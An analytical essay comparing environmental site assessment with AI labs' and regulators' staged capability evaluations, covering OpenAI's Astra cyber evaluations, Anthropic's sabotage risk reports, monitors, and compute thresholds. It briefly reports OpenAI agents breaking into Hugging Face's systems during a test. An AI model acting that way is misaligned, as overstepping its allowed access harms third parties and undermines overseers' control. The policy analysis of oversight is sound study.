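Such an error can begin in Phase I. ASTM warns that missing information about past uses or earlier investigations can make Phase II less effective. If nobody found the retired employee who remembered the back door, neither the Phase I report nor the sampling plan would mention it. The two stages are therefore not independent checks. Phase II can readily correct a mistaken suspicion of contamination, because the crew samples the suspected place, but it is much less likely to correct a mistaken belief that somewhere else is clean, because the crew may never sample there.

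One remedy is to take a few samples where the model predicts no contamination. In this example, a boring outside the back door would have exposed the error, and a groundwater sample in the path of the flow might have too. Such samples can be the best test of the model, but they are the hardest to justify to a client who is paying for each one, because they are the least likely to find anything.

### How far to trust a clean result

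A positive result from Phase II is usually strong evidence of contamination. If a competent laboratory finds PCE in the soil under a former dry cleaner, the main remaining questions are how far it has spread and whether some of it came from elsewhere. A negative result needs more interpretation because it applies directly only to the places, depths, dates and substances that the crew and laboratory covered.

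A clean Phase II result is still much better evidence than a clean Phase I report. The Connecticut Department of Environmental Protection considers a Phase I assessment unlikely to support a finding that no release occurred, and generally expects some sampling before anyone concludes that.

A site that passes Phase II sampling may still have a substantial chance of being contaminated. Suppose that assessors sample 200 former dry cleaners, of which 150 are contaminated, in line with the 2001 estimate of 75% for active ones. Suppose also that Phase II detects contamination at 90% of the contaminated sites, a figure invented for this example, and never reports it at a clean one. It would find 135 of the contaminated sites and miss 15, while all 50 clean sites would pass. Of the 65 sites with a clean report, 15 would be contaminated, or about 23%. That is a large improvement on 75%, but a clean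 report would still be a poor basis for telling future residents that the ground is clean.

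## How do AI developers and regulators stage their evaluations?

At the corner shop, a regulator sets the cleanup level, an environmental professional judges the evidence, and the buyer decides whether to drill. An AI developer usually does all three jobs itself, under its own policy. It picks the score that will count as worrying, runs the tests and decides what to do about the results. Some of these policies closely resemble the two-phase procedure for land. Under others, a worrying first result can lead to precautions without a second round of tests.

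### OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It defines two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

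Before release, every covered model goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of proxy tasks. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use its strongest settings, the best available software tools and a version that rarely refuses requests.

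The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If it judges that the model has crossed a capability threshold, it recommends safeguards. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as tests by outside specialists or a study in a physical laboratory. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

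As with a Phase I assessment, the evaluation can end if the first stage raises no concerns. The procedures differ more after a worrying result, because a REC is a reason to sample, while the Safety Advisory Group can respond to a high score by recommending safeguards without a deep dive. Even when automated tests suggest that a model is at or near the Critical threshold, the group has discretion over when to request a deep dive.

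OpenAI relies on automated tests mainly because it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up. It also plans periodic deep dives to check whether the automated tests are valid. These deep dives could serve as an audit sample if OpenAI ran them on a random selection of the models that had passed the automated tests, but its framework doesn't require this.

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In a separate May 2026 document about its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

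### The biology thresholds at work

The tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, show how the first stage works in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's results on four tests for the High threshold in biology:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
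| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI based these thresholds on the performance of human experts. On the virology test, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. About four-fifths of them scored below 31%, so OpenAI set the threshold at 31%.

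The last column adjusts for refusals, a problem that doesn't arise with soil samples. Astra is trained to refuse some dangerous questions, which can make its score understate its knowledge. OpenAI therefore counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on that knowledge. This is like a site assessor assuming that there is solvent under the locked back room. On the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, the adjustment adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers and moves Astra from well below the threshold to above it.

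Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, though it said further wet-lab studies might change this conclusion. OpenAI also suspects that two of those three tests are saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to be informative. Without them, one score would be above its threshold and one below, so the case for High depends partly on tests that OpenAI may soon retire.

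For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction and design. In one, the model had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. The best version of Astra scored 0.45 against an indicative threshold of 0.75. It also fell short on the other three tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds are difficult to set, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A regulator's cleanup level for PCE is also a matter of judgement, but it rests on much more evidence about how the measured quantity relates to harm.

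### Anthropic's two-stage test and why it became difficult

Anthropic's earlier procedure resembled a site assessment even more closely. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, staff began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if it did much better on automated tests in risky domains, by a margin that Anthropic defined in terms of computing power, or if six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. If neither applied, the policy required no further testing.

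If either did, Anthropic conducted a comprehensive assessment. Its staff worked out how someone might use the model to cause a catastrophe, made a serious effort to elicit the necessary capabilities in tests, and forecast whether later improvements would change the result. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the model was safely below the capability thresholds.

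The preliminary assessment tested for change since the last comprehensive assessment. The owner of the corner shop might likewise sample the lot once and later ask only whether anyone had used solvent since. That saves money if the original sampling was good. But if the last comprehensive assessment had missed a capability, a slightly stronger model would be wrongly cleared too.

In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It also completed one round of evaluations three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it had disclosed the missing techniques in an internal report, much as an assessor discloses a data gap.

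By 2025 it was becoming harder to show that a model was below a threshold. In May that year, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model would.

In a note dated 10 February 2026, Anthropic described a similar difficulty with its threshold for AI research, which was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. For any model that crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy required a written case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments that were more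 subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day as the note.

The note is evidence that a screen can stop being useful before any model has clearly failed it. If most new models fall in the uncertain range, someone must use judgement almost every time, and the test decides few cases. Anthropic stopped relying on this test to decide when to write a fuller analysis and used the model's general strength as the trigger, rather than trying to build a sharper test. Consultants do much the same when they list nearly every former dry cleaner as a REC.

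The comparison is imperfect because a REC leads to a new kind of evidence if the buyer agrees to pay for it, while a sabotage report may contain new tests or may just argue more carefully from results the developer already had. A fuller written argument makes it easier for others to find errors in the reasoning, but it can't replace missing tests.

### From thresholds to Risk Reports

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the two-stage procedure. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's released models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It brings together evidence about the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk.

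If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for its next report. For an internal model, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

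Version 3 still has capability thresholds, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed one. It now asks for a strong argument instead of a particular score. Anthropic has also separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace.

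The new approach lets Anthropic use whatever evidence seems most relevant, whereas a fixed test may force a developer to act on a score that everybody knows is out of date. But it also gives outsiders less to hold the company to. With an indicative threshold, a reader can compare the score with a number that the developer chose beforehand. A phrase like "significantly more capable" leaves Anthropic much more room to decide, after seeing the results, that a model doesn't qualify.

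### Three other company policies

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold. The company sets the threshold low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching the dangerous level of capability, allowing for progress between rounds of tests. An alert leads to a response plan, which may or may not include a more expensive test. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan.

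Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, resembles the two phases more closely. Staff first measure general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and advanced software engineering, because they expect these to improve before or alongside the dangerous ones. If a model's results are strong, staff then assess its capabilities in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks in more depth. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their appointees, make the final decision about release.

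This screen works a little like a records review, since it uses a broad characteristic of the model to decide whether to look for a specific hazard. It will probably work well as long as dangerous abilities depend on general ones. But it could easily miss a mediocre model trained intensively on virology, just as a records review could miss a solvent tank in an ordinary house.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, published a policy in the same month that has perhaps the clearest sequence. G42 starts with preliminary evaluations on public and in-house benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). If its model scores lower than another company's model that is known to be below a capability threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is also below that threshold. If the preliminary evaluations can't rule out a hazardous capability, G42 runs in-depth evaluations with more elicitation.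 An internal governance board oversees the process.

G42's shortcut saves a developer behind the frontier from repeating others' work. Its reliability depends on whether the benchmark measures the right thing and how thoroughly the other company tested its model. Similarly, an assessor who cleared the corner shop because a similar shop nearby had tested clean would need to know where the crew drilled at the other shop. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers such developers a similar series of thresholds, starting with general capability and moving through "pre-hazard" thresholds to those for hazardous capabilities.

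### Lighter and fuller evaluations in the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Each company defines the points at which it runs them, for example a date, a stage of development, an amount of computing power or a new group of users. These evaluations needn't meet the Code's full standards for rigour.

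If the results are worrying, the company must investigate more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full risk assessment. It must also carry out a full assessment before it puts the model on the EU market, though it may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides for itself whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It reports its decision on acceptability to the Commission's AI Office.

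Clean automated tests therefore have a different effect under the Code than under OpenAI's framework. They can justify waiting until the next planned assessment, but they don't excuse the developer from a full assessment before release. The equivalent for land would be a rule that buyers could rely on Phase I while a site stood empty but had to take samples before anyone moved in. Such a rule would cost more than the present system, but it would find contamination at some of the sites where Phase I missed it. The Code protects less than this comparison may suggest, because the company still has considerable freedom in how it carries out the full assessment.

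OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the Code, and also serves as the safety framework that California law requires. OpenAI explains that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't establish that it has. These evaluations are screens in the strict sense, and a developer can accept many false alarms from such a test as long as it rarely misses a real hazard.

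The document also shows how much a trigger depends on the harm its author has in mind. For legal purposes, OpenAI includes risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. In its Preparedness Framework, severe harm begins at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet for biology and cyberattacks, the legal document's top two capability tiers are worded almost the same as the framework's High and Critical levels. A model too weak to reach either tier could quite possibly contribute to an incident that meets the legal document's lower threshold of harm.

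The table compares these procedures with the one for land:

| Procedure | Screen | Trigger | Second stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site assessment | Records, interviews and a visit | A REC or significant data gap | Sampling and laboratory analysis | The buyer, sometimes at a lender's insistence |
| OpenAI (2025) | Automated tests | Scores near or above an indicative threshold, or doubt about the results | An optional deep dive | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
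| Anthropic, version 2 | Comparison with the last fully assessed model | A notable gain in capability or six months of better elicitation | Comprehensive assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3 | No fixed set of tests | The calendar, or a significantly more capable model | Risk Report or separate analysis | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
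| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests | An alert threshold | Response plan | Internal councils |
| Microsoft (2025) | Tests of general ability | Strong results | Deeper capability assessment | Senior executives |
| G42 (2025) | Benchmarks and comparison with other models | Failure to rule out a hazard | In-depth evaluation | Internal governance board |
| EU Code (2025) | Lighter evaluations at chosen points | A worrying result or a planned release | Full risk assessment | The company, which reports to the AI Office |

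### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's procedure had its hardest test so far in the summer of 2026. Until then, OpenAI had not placed any model above High. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws a software maker does not yet know about, in many important, well-protected real-world systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from only a general instruction.

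On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinion. OpenAI imposed controls at once, while testing continued. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Automated monitors began checking Astra for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

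Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. Afterward, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This interrupted some of Astra's training, but OpenAI ordered the pause because of the break-in, not because of Astra's test results.

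OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold. If the monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they paged staff, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI accepted these substantial delays and computing demands on the basis of incomplete tests.

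The fuller evidence that followed included a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra did much better than the previous model and also found two zero-days.

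In a laboratory, OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

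In tests by an outside company, Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results fit OpenAI's findings on how much Astra had improved, but they give less clear evidence about whether it could defeat the best-protected systems.

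On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier, once the new security requirements were in place. After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, and the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

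### Did OpenAI follow its own procedure?

OpenAI's early action was consistent with its framework, under which work on safeguards begins when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. The framework also calls for extra safeguards during the development of a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. A developer that waited for certainty would be exposed to the hazard until the tests were finished.

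It is harder to say whether OpenAI did enough. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. That satisfies the requirement if the controls it introduced in August amounted to the missing standard and were in place before the work continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, a milder commitment than a halt.

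OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version before releasing Astra. The public could read a summary of the safeguards in the system card, but had no standard from before August to compare them with. This is similar to a regulator setting the cleanup level for PCE after the soil results have arrived, except that OpenAI, unlike a soil laboratory, was also the regulator.

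In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did the assessing, in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Whether the team remains matters because much of the procedure depends on the judgement of the people who interpret the scores.

### Presuming a hazard before the tests are complete

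OpenAI had presumed other models dangerous before Astra. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cases in which it treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December 2025 the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk.

A builder could likewise assume that there is PCE under the corner shop and fit a vapour barrier beneath the new flats without waiting for soil results. The barrier would be a waste of money if sampling later found the ground clean, but if it found PCE, the residents would have had some protection from the start. The presumption makes sense when the barrier is cheap compared with the harm, or when sampling would take too long.

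The case for presuming danger is stronger for a model than for a site in one respect. PCE under an empty shop can spread before the laboratory results arrive, but usually slowly, and drilling a few holes carefully adds little risk. A model under test may need tools, network access and freedom to act, which it would also need to cause harm. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. If a model may be Critical, some safeguards therefore have to be in place before the second-stage tests to make those tests safe to run.

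The presumption also has a drawback. Once the barrier is in place, the builder has less reason to pay for sampling and may never learn whether there was any PCE. After imposing cybersecurity controls on Astra, OpenAI kept testing until it could replace "cannot rule out" with a finding. In biology, it treated the model as High and left open whether wet-lab studies would eventually show otherwise. If the barrier works, the residents of the flats may not mind whether anyone sampled, but an AI developer that leaves the question open loses a chance to learn how well its automated tests predict real danger. It will need that knowledge to interpret the next model's scores.

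OpenAI has since proposed applying precautions more widely. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The type of training would trigger this requirement, even if no test of the particular model had raised an alarm.

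## What can stand in for the records review when the subject is a model?

Before visiting the corner shop, the assessor learns from a 1972 street directory that a dry cleaner used to be there. Developers likewise know several things about a new model before they test it for danger: how much computing and what data they used to train it, which earlier model they started from, roughly how good it is at general tasks, and who will get to use it. They have these facts for ordinary business reasons and can look them up with almost no effort.

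A short automated test for dangerous abilities is more like the site visit, because someone has to run the model and see what it does. Developers' own procedures mostly begin with such tests, while laws tend to begin with a record of the amount of computing used.

### How the law counts training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, about 1,000 chips would take a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, and about 10,000 would take a year to reach 10²⁶. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely work at full speed.

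A developer can also estimate the total before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold, at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. These are the main thresholds in law as of December 2026:

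| Law | Threshold | Training that counts | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | All work to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | None, and regulators may also classify a model on other evidence | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
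| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU law, regulators presume that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks. In California, any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases the model. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A state department must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations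 by 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's threshold and revenue test. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws could be short-lived, because US Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

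### Is compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler favour compute for much the same reasons that an assessor likes a street directory. Compute costs little to measure, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing a developer's secrets. A developer can't easily reduce it without weakening the model, but could lower a benchmark score to avoid regulation while losing little real capability. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. In 2024 they estimated that renting chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

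The evidence that compute tracks danger rests on three approximate relationships. More compute reduces a model's loss, which measures its errors in prediction. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. But models have got worse at a few tasks as they grew, and some abilities seem to appear in jumps. Risk also depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it.

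Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Phase I works on the same principle, since an entry in a street directory can justify further investigation but not a cleanup. Heim and Koessler compare this use of compute to EPA's ecological risk assessments, which begin by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. But that check measures the pollutant itself, while a count of operations is further removed from any harm and is more like a record that some business once occupied the lot.

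Hooker (2024) makes the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker objects that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models have also improved quickly. On a public leaderboard, the best score for a model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion.

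These comparisons are good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence that compute is uninformative among models of the same generation. Parameters are not the same as compute, because a developer can train a small model on much more data. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but points out that the frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both observations can be true if the models trained with the most compute each year are usually the most capable, while the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling.

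The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Hooker mainly criticises compute as a measure of risk, while Heim and Koessler defend it as a reason to evaluate a model further. Their defence works well for models above the threshold, where a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary evaluation, but less well for models below it, which may get no further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler accept that some of these models could be dangerous and expect other rules to address part of that risk.

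Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a fixed share of models, based on an index of several measures. That would keep the workload manageable, but the share examined would stay the same even if models became more dangerous. If 60 of 200 models were hazardous and regulators examined only the top 10%, they would miss at least 40 hazardous models.

### Reasoning, distillation and later training

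Since 2024, developers have found more ways to improve a model that add little or nothing to its training compute. The most important is reasoning at run time, in which a model works through many intermediate steps, or makes several attempts, before it answers. None of the thresholds in the table include the operations a model performs while answering. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it explained that advances in reasoning could lead to new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm".

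*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much run-time compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A model below a legal threshold might therefore match one above it by working longer on each answer, although an older model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of the extra compute. The paper suggests keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models given extra training to benefit from long reasoning. If nearly every new model receives that training, however, the rule amounts to a single threshold of 10²⁴ and catches many more models.

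Distillation is another way around the compute count. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a student could therefore fall below the EU threshold, though regulators could still classify it using benchmarks and other indicators. California's law counts the compute used for later changes to a model along with the compute used to train the original, but its definition doesn't mention distillation. A student trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations might well fall outside that definition, even if its teacher had used 3 × 10²⁶.

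Later training also improves a model more than its share of the operations would suggest. Fine-tuning, further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and spends another 1% on improving it, the legal total would be 2.02 × 10²⁵, about a fifth of California's threshold, but the model might perform like one trained with 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶.

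These methods let capable models stay under the thresholds, and growing budgets also push more models over them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold may therefore produce both more false alarms and more misses over time.

Even so, critics and defenders largely agree on a modest role for compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several ways to evade the thresholds but still values them as an easy, imperfect way to pick out models for attention. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rejects the claim that training compute determines capability at the frontier but would keep the thresholds as a "pre-screen". The evidence supports testing a model because its training compute is high much more strongly than it supports skipping tests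 because the compute is low.

### Descent from a model already tested

A developer that has thoroughly tested one model may hope to rely on those tests for models derived from it. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures when it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes a model it has already judged to be below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that the new version's capability has increased significantly. (To quantize a model is to store its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run.) The equivalent on land would be a small lot cut from a larger parcel that a crew had already sampled.

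How safe the inference is depends on what the developer did to the parent. Quantizing only discards precision, so it is unlikely to create a new ability. Fine-tuning is riskier because it trains the model on new material. A model that could answer few virology questions might answer many more after training on thousands of virology papers, just as a clean lot may become contaminated after a dry cleaner opens there.

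As with Anthropic's old preliminary assessment, a mistake in the original test carries over to every later model. Small changes may also add up. If a developer made five updates that each improved some ability by 10%, each update might look insignificant, but the last model would be about 61% better than the original. Comparing the last model with its most recent fully tested ancestor, rather than its immediate parent, would reveal the accumulated change.

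OpenAI's framework brings distilled models and incremental updates back into testing if their capability rises significantly and unexpectedly, but a developer can hardly find such a rise without measuring something. A few quick tests on every descendant would make the rule much safer, though there may be no one to run them outside the company. Hooker observes that developers often publish models partway through their development and that others then continue the training, so nobody may have a complete record.

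A model's descent is more useful as a reason for suspicion than as a reason to clear it. In Ann Arbor, leaking tanks on the parent parcel gave assessors a reason to suspect a lot that had held only houses and parking. Similarly, an earlier version of New York's bill, available on the New York State Senate website, covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model. The amended law dropped that test. The test would have produced some false alarms, since a very small distilled model may not retain a dangerous skill, but it would have covered distilled models that a count of training operations can miss.

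OpenAI's rule also matters less now than when the company wrote it. GPT-6 Astra is above the High threshold, so the company can't use the rule to clear Astra's descendants.

### What the training data can reveal

The training data may be the closest equivalent to a list of chemicals kept on a site. If a developer trained a model on laboratory protocols for growing viruses, an evaluator would have good reason to test whether the model can help someone grow them. The revoked US order tried to use this idea by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic sequences of organisms.

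Hooker's account of that threshold is discouraging. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. The rule probably didn't cover other models that could work with biological sequences but were trained mainly on other data. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological material below half of the training data. The threshold could therefore flag safe models and miss dangerous ones, although nobody had established which of these models were dangerous.

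Outsiders have even less information. The report that California requires at release must list a model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, among other things, but it need not describe the training data. Even a full inventory of that data would omit what a user supplies later. Hooker points out that someone could paste sensitive biological material into a long prompt or connect the model to a searchable library. A reviewer also may not recognise harmful data on sight. An inventory would still help in deciding what to test first, as a former tenant's purchase orders would at the corner shop.

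### Can general scores predict dangerous ones?

Developers routinely measure how well a model reasons, writes software or answers science questions. These scores are probably a better guide than compute to what the model can do, because they include the effects of better data and later training. Microsoft's policy uses them to decide which models to examine more deeply. But it is hard to infer a specific danger from a general score. Even within one field, Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative threshold on the virology test and below it on finding errors in published laboratory protocols.

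Predicting the next model is harder still. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to ensure that a model that passed its tests would stay below the dangerous level even if scaled up roughly sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but Anthropic said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

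A screen based on past scores is more useful if abilities improve smoothly, because a model well below a threshold then gives some assurance that the next one will be below it too. If abilities jump, past scores give little assurance, and the developer has to test each new model.

Newer work has tried to improve the prediction by including run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes, as an admittedly imperfect measure of capability, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two quantities:

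capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)

Suppose a and b both equal 1, and run-time compute is the number of operations used for one answer. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that uses 10¹⁴ per answer scores 26 + 14 = 40. A model trained with a hundredth as many operations, 10²⁴, that uses 10¹⁷ per answer scores higher, at 24 + 17 = 41.

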